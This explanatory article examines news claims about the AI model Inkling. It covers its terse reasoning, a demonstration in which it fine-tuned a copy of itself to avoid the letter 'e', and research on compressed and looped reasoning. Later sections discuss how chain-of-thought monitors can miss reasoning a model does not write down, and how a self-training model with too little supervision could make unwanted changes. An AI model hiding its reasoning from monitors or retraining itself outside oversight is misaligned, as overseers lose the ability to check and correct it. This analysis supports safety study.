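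The best defence of the reports is that "judged" is shorthand for what training selected. People who work with these models use similar shorthand. Viswanath explains in *Adaptive Reasoning with RLVR* that when an attempt scores above its group's average, the model learns to "do more of this". Nobody takes this to mean that the model reads an instruction and agrees to follow it. A journalist could likewise write that Inkling found some of its words wasteful. For the words that disappeared, the token penalty was probably larger than their contribution to the score, which is a reasonable definition of waste. An editor who knew the penalty and how much each word helped might have cut many of the same words.

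The lab describes a loss of grammar in Inkling's reasoning. A model that writes "r = 3" instead of a sentence about r has shortened the wording of a step but still carried it out. The claim that Inkling judged long reasoning wasteful is therefore wrong about what it dropped, even if the claim is meant as shorthand.

The lab describes a shift over the course of training, and the mechanism above would produce one gradually, with Inkling writing both terse and wordy attempts for much of that time. "Judged" also suggests that the model reached a conclusion at a particular moment and then changed its behaviour, but it's hard to identify such a moment in this process.

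Most seriously, the word credits the model with a decision its developers made. Inkling became more efficient under a reward that its developers had designed for that purpose, but readers of the reports could easily think it had overruled them to save computing power.

Something like a judgement inside the finished model is harder to rule out. A model trained with a token penalty would benefit from estimating whether more reasoning is likely to help, so that it could stop once an answer was secure. Inkling may have learned to do something like this. But training would have produced that ability, and using it during a response would not change the model's weights, so it would not support the claim that Inkling decided during training to change how it reasons.

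Since the weights are public, outsiders could test part of this by keeping the effort level the same, telling Inkling in the prompt that tokens are free, and checking whether its reasoning becomes fully grammatical again. If the reasoning stayed clipped, that would suggest a fixed habit, whereas a return to full grammar would mean that Inkling's wording depends at least partly on such statements. Even that would not prove the model was making a judgement, because it learned through training to respond to the effort level and might have learned to respond to these statements in the same way.

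### What the rising scores show

Inkling's scores on reasoning tests, including the US school mathematics competition AIME, rose log-linearly throughout the same training. This is good evidence that the terser reasoning still worked.

The lab's chart is weaker evidence that becoming terser did no harm. Reinforcement learning was also teaching Inkling better ways to solve problems, and a large gain from these could hide a small loss from terser wording. For example, if better methods added ten points and terser wording took away one, the chart would show a rise of nine. The lab says the final response was unaffected, so it may have checked for such a loss, but it does not describe a test.

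### What the lab did not publish

Neither the announcement nor Thinking Machines Lab's model card states how much shorter the reasoning became, although the model card describes safety tests for strategic deception and sabotage, where a readable chain of thought would be useful. Latent Space quoted an early reaction that called Inkling's reasoning "sharp and concise", but that describes the finished model and doesn't show how wordy it was at the start of reinforcement learning.

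Average token counts from before and after training would help, but they would not show whether the model shortened the wording of its steps or left some steps out. The length of a chain of thought is the number of steps multiplied by the average number of tokens in each. Suppose a model starts with 20 steps of 50 tokens, for a total of 1,000, and ends with a total of 700. It could have kept all 20 steps and cut them to 35 tokens each, or kept 50 tokens per step and written only 14 steps. Only the first change matches the lab's description. To tell the two apart, the lab would have to compare many solutions to the same problems at the same effort level.

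Other researchers have published some of these figures for their own models. For example, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports that in an experiment designed to shorten reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model used 50% fewer tokens with a loss of accuracy below 5%. The reduction depended on how hard the problem was. Equivalent figures for Inkling would show whether the compression was a minor change of style or a large part of its efficiency.

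The lab also did not publish a training run without the token cost, which would best test its claim that "efficiency alone" caused the change. If Inkling's reasoning stayed wordy in that run, the lab's explanation would be much stronger. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives some indirect support, because it trained without such a cost and its reasoning grew longer, but it is a different model and its training differed in many other ways. Raschka complains of a similar omission for Inkling's architecture, since no experiment in the release isolates the effect of one of its unusual components.

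If the reasoning became terse even without the cost, something else must have contributed, and a limit on the length of each attempt could have done so. Thinking Machines Lab cuts off each attempt at 1,024 tokens in one of its recipes for school mathematics, and a model that runs out of space before answering will normally be marked wrong. Clipped sentences make that less likely. Inkling's asynchronous training could also have favoured short attempts, since they finish first and may be overrepresented in the updates unless the developer corrects for this. The lab has not disclosed the limit it used for Inkling or whether it made such a correction.

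A complete second run would have taken a lot of computing power, since reinforcement learning used most of the compute after pretraining. A smaller experiment could still have been informative, such as briefly training two copies of the same early version, one with the token penalty and one without.

It would also help to know whether the terse style appeared at every effort level. The lab varied the penalty per token across samples, so the pressure to be brief was probably much weaker at high effort. If the reasoning was just as terse there, the model may have carried over a habit it learned mainly at lower effort levels.

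Finally, the lab calls the reasoning "comprehensible" without saying who read it or how they decided. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose measuring legibility and coverage, both of which a capable language model can score automatically. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Clipped sentences could be easy to follow and still omit a necessary step, so Inkling would need to score well on both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines how the usefulness of written reasoning for oversight changes with reinforcement learning. Scores from several points in Inkling's training would show whether its reasoning became harder to check as it became shorter.

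Thinking Machines Lab studied this question for a later model, Inkling 2 Mini, released in November. That model runs its middle layers three times for each token, so it can do more calculation without writing anything down. In a research model that let the lab vary the number of passes, the chain of thought became shorter with more passes but "stayed legible throughout". This does not answer the question for the July model, Inkling, because the later experiment changed how much calculation the model did per token, while Inkling's reasoning became terser through training with a fixed design.

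## How Inkling fine-tuned a copy of itself in a demonstration

The claim that Inkling learned to retrain itself probably comes from the launch demonstration in which it fine-tuned itself to avoid the letter "e". Thinking Machines Lab wanted to show what customizing a model involves.

The lab picked this goal because "prompting alone cannot reliably achieve" it. Avoiding "e", the most common letter in English, means doing without "the", "he", "she" and most past tenses. A language model also processes text as tokens, which don't directly show how a word is spelled.

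### The steps of the demonstration

Inkling ran inside OpenCode, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands on a computer. In the transcript Thinking Machines Lab published, a user tells Inkling to fine-tune itself so that it never uses the letter "e" in its responses, and "then switch to the updated you". Inkling replies with a plan to create training data and an objective, fine-tune the current model, compare the result with the original and switch to the new weights.

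Inkling then wrote a 70-line file. The announcement shows fewer than 20 of those lines, including a statement of the goal, an instruction for writing answers without the letter "e", a scoring function and a threshold of 10. Another setting turns off the "teacher", which usually means a second model that supplies example answers.

According to the lab, Inkling generated the training examples itself. The lab doesn't explain how, but the settings suggest a common method. The model answers many questions with an instruction in its prompt to avoid the letter "e", a program discards every answer that contains one, and the model then trains on the remaining answers with the instruction removed. If Inkling obeyed the rule in one answer out of five, a thousand attempts would give about 200 answers without an "e", and training on those could make the model follow the rule much more often.

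Next, Inkling started the training job. According to the log in Thinking Machines Lab's announcement, the job was 32 batches in each of 3 epochs, or 96 steps. A batch is a group of examples that the program processes before adjusting the weights once, and an epoch is one pass through all the examples. The log doesn't include the batch size, so the number of answers in the dataset can't be calculated from these figures.

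The log also shows that the job used supervised training, not the reinforcement learning that made Inkling's reasoning terser. The scoring function could help select examples and test the result, but it did not act as a reward during the 96 training steps.

The process took about 27 minutes and ended with a pass. Inkling then ran a script that gave a supervisor program the location of the new weights, and ended its turn so the supervisor could start the new version.

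The user asked the new version what to do when their team finally releases a large language model. It answered in one 26-word sentence that starts "As your group puts out a big AI, you should party". The model replaced "team", "releases" and "large language model", which all contain an "e".

### How Tinker changes a model

To use Tinker, the service that did the training, a customer writes a short program that can run on an ordinary computer, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation. The program supplies the data and a loss function, which measures how far the model is from producing the desired output. Tinker does the heavy calculation on the lab's machines. This is useful with a model as large as Inkling, which needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory to run in its standard format, according to the lab's model card.

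The program mostly repeats two commands. The first calculates how each trainable weight should change to reduce the loss, and the second makes the change. Other commands generate text from the current model and save its weights.

Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. According to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, a Tinker user samples from the base model plus the adapter.

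The weights in one part of a model form a large grid of numbers, or matrix, W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

adapted weights = W + B × A

As an illustration, if W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Training adjusts only B and A, so removing them restores the original model.

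The fine-tuning job produced an adapted copy and left Inkling's original 975 billion parameters unchanged, so the ordinary Inkling that people download still uses the letter "e".

### What the pass proves

The scoring function is very simple:

score = 0 if the answer contains "e" or "E", and 10 otherwise

The function receives both the question and the answer, but it never uses the question. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France:

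| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | 0 |
| Paris. | 10 |
| London. | 10 |
| (blank) | 10 |

The first answer is correct but fails because "the" and "France" contain the letter "e", while the third is wrong but gets full marks. An answer in Chinese would also get full marks. So would one containing "café", because computers normally treat "é" and "e" as different characters.

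Inkling's instruction for writing the examples called for long, natural and grammatical answers, so the training data may have been much better than the score required, but the score measured none of these qualities. The only published answer is sensible, if a little stiff, and one answer isn't enough to tell how often the new model makes sense.

This kind of rule risks a loss of meaning. Stony Brook University's *AI Rewrote The Great Gatsby Without the Letter E, and it Worked* describes a project that used AI to rewrite the novel without particular letters. Leaving out any one of the 16 least common letters did little harm to the meaning, but the meaning declined steeply for more common letters, of which "E" is the most common.

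Short answers also score better, because a single "e" is enough to fail. If each word has a 1% chance of containing an "e", a 26-word answer passes about 77% of the time and a 200-word answer only 13%. Discarding the failures would leave mostly short examples, and the model could learn to keep its answers short as well as to avoid "e". We can't tell from one short reply whether this happened.

Along with the pass, the program recorded that the objective had improved. Inkling had planned to compare the new model with the original, so this presumably means the new one had a higher average score. The lab did not publish either score or the number of test questions, or say whether those questions also appeared in the training data. Almost any English paragraph contains an "e", so the original model would have scored close to zero on ordinary questions, and even a modest gain would count as an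 improvement. But if the threshold of 10 applied to the average, every test answer must have avoided the letter, which would be a much stronger result.

The new model improved only at avoiding the letter "e", and is probably worse for most purposes. If it also followed the rule in code, it would struggle to write Python, where the basic words "def", "else" and "return" all contain the letter. The scoring function is written in Python, so the model would have difficulty writing another fine-tuning job.

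### Who did what

The lab's summary is that Inkling wrote its own fine-tuning job, ran it and evaluated the result. This is a fair description of the model's part, but people had prepared a good deal beforehand:

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the goal and asking for the switch | The lab's staff |
| Writing the objective and scoring function | Inkling |
| Generating the training examples | Inkling |
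| Supplying the general training code | The lab's Tinker Cookbook, a library of ready-made programs |
| Starting the job | Inkling |
| Calculating and applying the changes to the adapter | Tinker |
| Requesting the switch to the new weights | Inkling, with a script |
| Starting the new version | The supervisor program |

It is less clear who wrote the script for switching weights. The transcript labels this step a "skill", which in a coding program usually means instructions that someone has prepared for the model. The transcript shows Inkling writing only the objective file, so the staff may well have built the rest of the pipeline.

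The demonstration was genuine even though Inkling used ready-made code. Thinking Machines Lab expects some of its human customers to plug their own data into existing programs from the Cookbook, and its research guidance recommends starting from the closest existing example. A person doing the same job would probably have written about as much new code as Inkling did.

### Whether Inkling retrained itself

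In one sense Inkling fine-tuned itself, because it prepared and started a training job that produced a version of Inkling with different behaviour. "Fine-tuned a copy of itself" would be more exact.

The demonstration took place after Inkling's main training and at a person's request, so it does not match the account in the news reports. Neither the request nor the published part of the objective mentions the chain of thought or the cost of tokens.

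The fine-tuning could still have affected the copy's reasoning by accident. The lab's research guidance advises including a reasoning model's thinking in its training data. If Inkling's examples contained only final answers, the copy may have learned to reason less before answering. The lab did not publish the examples or any measurements of the copy's reasoning, so this is only a possibility. Any such change would not affect the Inkling that the lab released.

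Mishra anticipated the misunderstanding five days after the launch in *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026). The guide calls self-fine-tuning a notable new capability but explains that the model does not change its own weights autonomously during a normal conversation. To fine-tune itself, Inkling needs coding tools and access to a training service. Without them, it could only write a plan for doing so.

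Other coverage was easier to misread. A summary on the news site Fast Feed ends by reporting that the lab used Inkling "to fine-tune and improve itself". The lab uses the model in that sentence, but a writer shortening it could easily leave out the lab and report that the model improved itself. There is no direct evidence that *Exame* or the Russian outlets worked from this summary.

The word "learned" is also defensible in one sense. The lab trained Inkling to work inside many different coding programs and varied the available tools so that the model would not depend on a particular set. Inkling presumably used these general skills to run the fine-tuning job. It had learned during training to do the kind of work that retraining a model requires, though it did not retrain itself then.

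### What is notable about the demonstration

Fine-tuning normally takes someone who can prepare data, write a test, run the training software and deal with its errors. Inkling went from a two-sentence request to a working new version in about half an hour. This matters to a company that sells fine-tuning, because customers who can describe the behaviour they want but can't write the code could have a model do the fine-tuning.

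A goal based on the letter "e" is unusually easy to automate, since a computer can check it perfectly with one line of code. Most businesses want things that are much harder to score, such as accurate legal summaries or polite replies to complaints. Inkling also wrote the objective, the examples and the scoring function, so if it had misunderstood the goal, the same mistake could have affected all three and the new model could still have passed. A customer would be wise to test the new model on questions that a person had written separately.

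Such a test should cover more than the intended change, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. The lab wrote at launch that it was still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safety. The published transcript includes no safety check before the switch to the new weights.

The lab published one successful run and did not report how many attempts it took. Benchmarks give a better idea of how well models do this kind of work in general. PostTrainBench, for example, tests how well AI agents can further train language models. When Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Small in November, it reported that the model scored 31.9%, compared with 36.8% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 31.5% for Kimi K3. Several companies' models can therefore attempt to run a training job, but their results leave a lot of room for improvement.

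A model that can run its own training could make unwanted changes if someone gave it the tools and too little supervision. Before releasing the July model, the lab tested it for loss of control, including its ability to act independently, deceive strategically and sabotage work. It found Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities" in this area. In the demonstration, the lab supplied the request, the Tinker account and the program that loaded the new weights, and withholding any one of them would have prevented the switch.

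## How other models came to reason in fewer words

Thinking Machines Lab, which developed Inkling, cites a similar shift toward concise reasoning during reinforcement learning in SWE-1.7, a programming model from Cognition, the US company behind the coding agent Devin. Half a year earlier, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company Xiaomi had deliberately shortened several models' reasoning. If reasoning regularly gets shorter when developers penalize length, Inkling's change doesn't need a special explanation, such as a decision by the model.

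### Concise reasoning in SWE-1.7

Cognition released SWE-1.7 on 8 July 2026, a week before Inkling. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) list concise reasoning among the tendencies the model "acquired as a result of our training setup". Like Thinking Machines Lab, they present it as a by-product of training.

The training included an "alternating length penalty", meant to make the model's output shorter but no less correct. The name suggests that the penalty applied in some stretches of training and not in others, which would give the model a chance to recover any accuracy it lost. Pan and colleagues mention the penalty when discussing long programming jobs, which can produce more text than the model can take in at once. SWE-1.7 learned to handle these jobs by summarizing its progress and continuing from the summary. Concise writing helps with this even without a penalty, because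 it leaves more room for the rest of the job.

The model's scores rose during the same training. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, one of Cognition's own programming tests, SWE-1.7 scored 42.3%, against 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code, a Moonshot AI model from the family Cognition started with. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-1.7 scored 81.5% and Kimi K2.7 Code scored 72.7%. As with Inkling, the rise doesn't show that the shorter reasoning did no harm.

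SWE-1.7 may also have inherited some of its concision from Kimi K2.7 Code. The research firm SemiAnalysis, citing Moonshot's documentation, notes that Kimi K2.7 Code used about 30% fewer thinking tokens than the version before it.

An earlier Cognition model had instead come to reason at greater length. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reported that the model was learning to think harder and take more turns on difficult problems. Staff who used it also noticed that it overthought and checked its own work too much. Reasoning often lengthened in this way in earlier reinforcement learning that did not penalize token use, as it did in DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

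SWE-1.7 did not stop overthinking either. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the September announcement of the next model, mentions user complaints that SWE-1.7 explored too much and overthought simple tasks. On FrontierCode, SWE-1.7 averaged 127 steps per task, where a step is an action such as reading a file or running a test, and it typically took 48 steps before its first real edit. A model can therefore reason concisely at each step and still take far more steps than a task needs.

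For SWE-2, Cognition put the cost of the whole attempt into the reward:

reward = success − penalty for the effort level × cost of the attempt

Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The formula is close to the one Raschka suspected the lab had used for Inkling, with a different penalty at each effort level. Cognition chose each penalty from the starting model's own tradeoff between success and cost. Suppose that at medium effort, spending another dollar on a task would raise the success rate by five percentage points. A penalty of 0.05 per dollar exactly cancels that gain, so the model scores no better by spending more or less. Its average reward rises only if it becomes more efficient, by succeeding more often at the same cost or equally often at a lower one.

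At medium effort, SWE-2 took 53 steps per task and made its first edit after 18. It scored higher than SWE-1.7 and cost 81% less. The new reward doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Cognition also started from a stronger model, Kimi K3. Cognition thinks SWE-2 explores less because it is better at judging which parts of a program matter.

### Shortening reasoning on purpose

A penalty on every token can teach a model to give up quickly on problems it nearly always fails. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a wrong answer scores −2 after 20,000 tokens but only −0.01 after 100. Once the model gives up quickly, it has little chance of ever learning to solve those problems.

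*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by penalizing length only on problems the model has already mastered. In the main experiment, the model attempts each problem eight times, and length affects the reward only if all eight attempts are right. In that case, attempts up to the median length keep their full reward of 1. Above the median, the penalty rises linearly with length, reaching 1 for the longest attempt.

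For example, suppose the eight correct attempts take 6,000, 7,000, 8,000, 9,000, 11,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 16,000 tokens. The median is 10,000, so the rewards are:

| Length of the attempt | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 9,000 tokens (four attempts) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 11,000 tokens | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 12,000 tokens | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 14,000 tokens | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 16,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 |

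The model never has to meet a length that it hasn't already achieved on that problem. But the target is the median length of its attempts, which falls as the attempts get shorter, so training keeps pushing the model to shorten them. Li and colleagues therefore stop the compression stage when accuracy begins a sustained fall.

They count the tokens in the whole response, including the final answer. Otherwise, the model could avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the answer. Inkling could have done the same if Thinking Machines Lab penalized only the chain of thought, but the lab reported that the final response was unaffected, which suggests that Inkling didn't.

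Li and colleagues ran their main experiment on MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from Xiaomi with 7 billion parameters, using 113,000 mathematics problems. Problems that the model had mastered made up 10% of each training batch, and the rest of the batch trained it for accuracy in the usual way. The researchers then tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts at each question:

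| Training step | Reduction in average length | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 |

The paper's summary gives a reduction of 20–40% "with comparable or higher accuracy". In this experiment, the model lost almost no accuracy at the lower end of that range and nearly three points near the top. The larger loss might count as comparable accuracy for a company answering millions of routine questions, but not for someone using the model for difficult mathematics.

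The researchers also tried penalizing long attempts on all problems, whether or not the model had mastered them. This shortened the reasoning more slowly and gave a worse tradeoff between length and accuracy. Cutting off attempts at the target length made training unstable. Responses grew longer on average, and many contained meaningless repetition.

Although the compression training used only mathematics, the model also became more concise in other subjects. Li and colleagues tested a version that had lost three points on AIME:

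| Test | What it covers | Change in length | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | −34.8% | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | −33.4% | +1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | −31.8% | +3.7 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | −22.8% | +0.9 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −22.1% | −1.3 |

Li and colleagues attribute some of the improvements to fewer responses running into the length limit. In mathematics, the model shortened its responses by 41.6% on MATH500, a fairly easy test, and by 31.7% on the harder AIME 2025. The reductions in other subjects make it more plausible that Inkling's terse style could spread across different kinds of problems without the lab training it separately on each.

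Much of the reduction disappeared when the researchers returned to training for accuracy alone. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from Alibaba, 15 steps of compression shortened responses by 21%, but after another 145 steps of accuracy training they were only 10% shorter than at the start. After a second round of compression and accuracy training, the model's accuracy was more than one point above where it started, but it was only 3% more concise. MiMo-7B-RL also finished about one point more accurate and 3% more concise. These results support the claim of higher accuracy, but the final reductions in length were far smaller than 20–40%.

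This fits the explanation that a penalty on length keeps reasoning short. When the researchers removed the penalty, training again favored longer attempts that were slightly more accurate. Inkling might also have become wordier if Thinking Machines Lab had continued its training without the per-token penalty.

Li and colleagues set out to shorten a model's reasoning, measured the result and chose when to stop. Thinking Machines Lab also wanted Inkling to use fewer tokens, but it did not plan for Inkling to drop grammar. Li and colleagues' reward did not specify a style either, and their measurements of length and accuracy don't show whether their model cut words or steps. The study is good evidence that pressure on length shortens reasoning, but it doesn't show whether clipped grammar is the usual result.

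### Reasoning that the model does not write down

A model can also write less if it does more calculation for each token. Thinking Machines Lab took this approach with its small model Inkling 2 Mini.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which performs a calculation on the previous layer's output. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs 12 in the middle of the stack three times. Each token goes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layer calculations, although the model stores weights for only 24 layers. Researchers call this design a looped transformer. In principle, it lets a model complete an intermediate step, such as 17 × 3 = 51, during the extra passes and write only what comes after.

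Thinking Machines Lab tested how well people can monitor such a model's reasoning. It used the research version with a variable number of passes so that differences between two runs would come from the number of passes and not from separate training.

One test measured what the model could do with no written reasoning. The lab reports the result as a time horizon, which relates the difficulty of a question to how long a person needs to answer it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes one way to measure this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers estimate how long each question takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil, then find the difficulty at which a model that has to answer immediately is right half the time. Some of the human times come from existing data or small trials, and another AI model estimated the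 rest, so the figures in seconds are approximate.

Thinking Machines Lab's research model had a time horizon of 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. On this kind of measure, the model with three passes could answer about half of the questions that take a person 37 seconds, though the lab may have used different questions from Redwood's. For longer work, such as a programming task that takes hours, the model still needs to write down intermediate results.

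Extra passes helped most on problems that required many steps in order. On a benchmark of such problems, the model kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had used in training. Extra passes did not improve its scores on tests of factual knowledge. Every pass reuses the same weights, so adding passes gives the model more computation to apply to what it knows but no more room to store facts.

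Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026), an article on a Japanese site about models that people can run themselves, reprints the lab's scores for different numbers of passes:

| Benchmark | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 0.7% | 47.4% | 48.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 56.3% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
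| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 29.4% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| OmniDocBench v1.6 (reading documents) | 86.6% | 92.1% | 92.5% |

Most of the improvement came between one pass and three. But the one-pass scores probably exaggerate the benefit of looping, because the model's weights had adapted to several passes. A model trained from the start to use one pass would likely have scored higher than 0.7% on DeepSWE.

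The lab's announcement says that looping helps Inkling 2 Mini reach the right answer with fewer tokens, though the model can still use more tokens than others. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that it used an average of about 152,000 output tokens per task on the company's Intelligence Index. Qwen3.8 27B, an Alibaba model with the same overall score, used about 110,000. Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38% more but needed about 2.8 times less computation because it uses far fewer parameters for each token. Looping may still save tokens compared with running the same model with fewer passes, and the lab found that the research model's chain of thought became shorter with more passes.

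### What shorter reasoning costs the reader

Thinking Machines Lab also found that the shorter reasoning stayed legible. This is reassuring about the remaining text, but a reader can understand every sentence of a chain of thought without learning how the model reached its answer.

The multiplication 17 × 23 shows the difference. "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51, total 391" is terse, but anyone who knows arithmetic can follow it. If the model used those partial results to get 391, the text also reflects how it reached the answer. A looped model might instead calculate 391 internally and write only "391", which is legible but doesn't show the method. A model could even do the same calculation internally and then write out the two partial products because its training examples contained such explanations. The reader would see the same text as in the first case and could easily conclude, wrongly,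 that the model had used the partial products to get the answer.

Researchers can test for this by changing the reasoning, for example by replacing 340 with 350, and letting the model continue. If it now answers 401, it was relying on the written number. If it still answers 391 without comment, it probably had another way of getting the result. It may also have corrected the mistake, so one trial isn't conclusive. Judging only whether the text is clear would not reveal the difference.

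The lab acknowledges in its announcement that looping lets the model "reason longer without writing its reasoning down", which matters for people who oversee a model by reading its chain of thought. The short summary of Constantin's *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026) quotes only "Looping allows the model to reason longer", so a reader might expect a longer chain of thought.

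The July model, Inkling, has no such extra passes before it writes a token. It could still have learned to make better use of the computation it has, perhaps by combining two easy steps it used to write separately. But it had much less room to move its reasoning out of the text than a model that runs half of its layers three times.

Redwood Research has proposed a measure of how much sequential reasoning a model's design allows it to do without writing. Redwood deliberately excluded some choices in later training that can make the written reasoning easier or harder to interpret. By this measure, Inkling would score the same before and after its reasoning became terse, but looping would raise Inkling 2 Mini's score. Redwood is especially concerned about designs that could carry unwritten reasoning forward through an entire long text. Inkling 2 Mini's loop is more limited because it ends after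 three passes, and the model must then produce a token.

Shorter reasoning can also help readers. Inkling 2 Mini writes an average of 152,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, or about 114,000 words at roughly three words for every four tokens. A person reading 240 words a minute would need around eight hours to read them. Cutting 30% of the words without losing any steps would save more than two hours. Few people would read even the shorter version in full, so another AI model often checks the reasoning instead.

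OpenAI's study of monitorability found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. This doesn't show that clipped grammar makes reasoning harder to check, because longer chains usually contain more steps as well as more words, and a monitor may benefit mainly from the steps. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would have to compare full and clipped versions of the same reasoning.

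A reader who finds a terse passage unclear can ask the model to explain it. OpenAI found that such follow-up questions improved monitoring. The explanation may be clearer than the original, but the model writes it after reaching its answer, so it can include steps the model didn't use to reach that answer.
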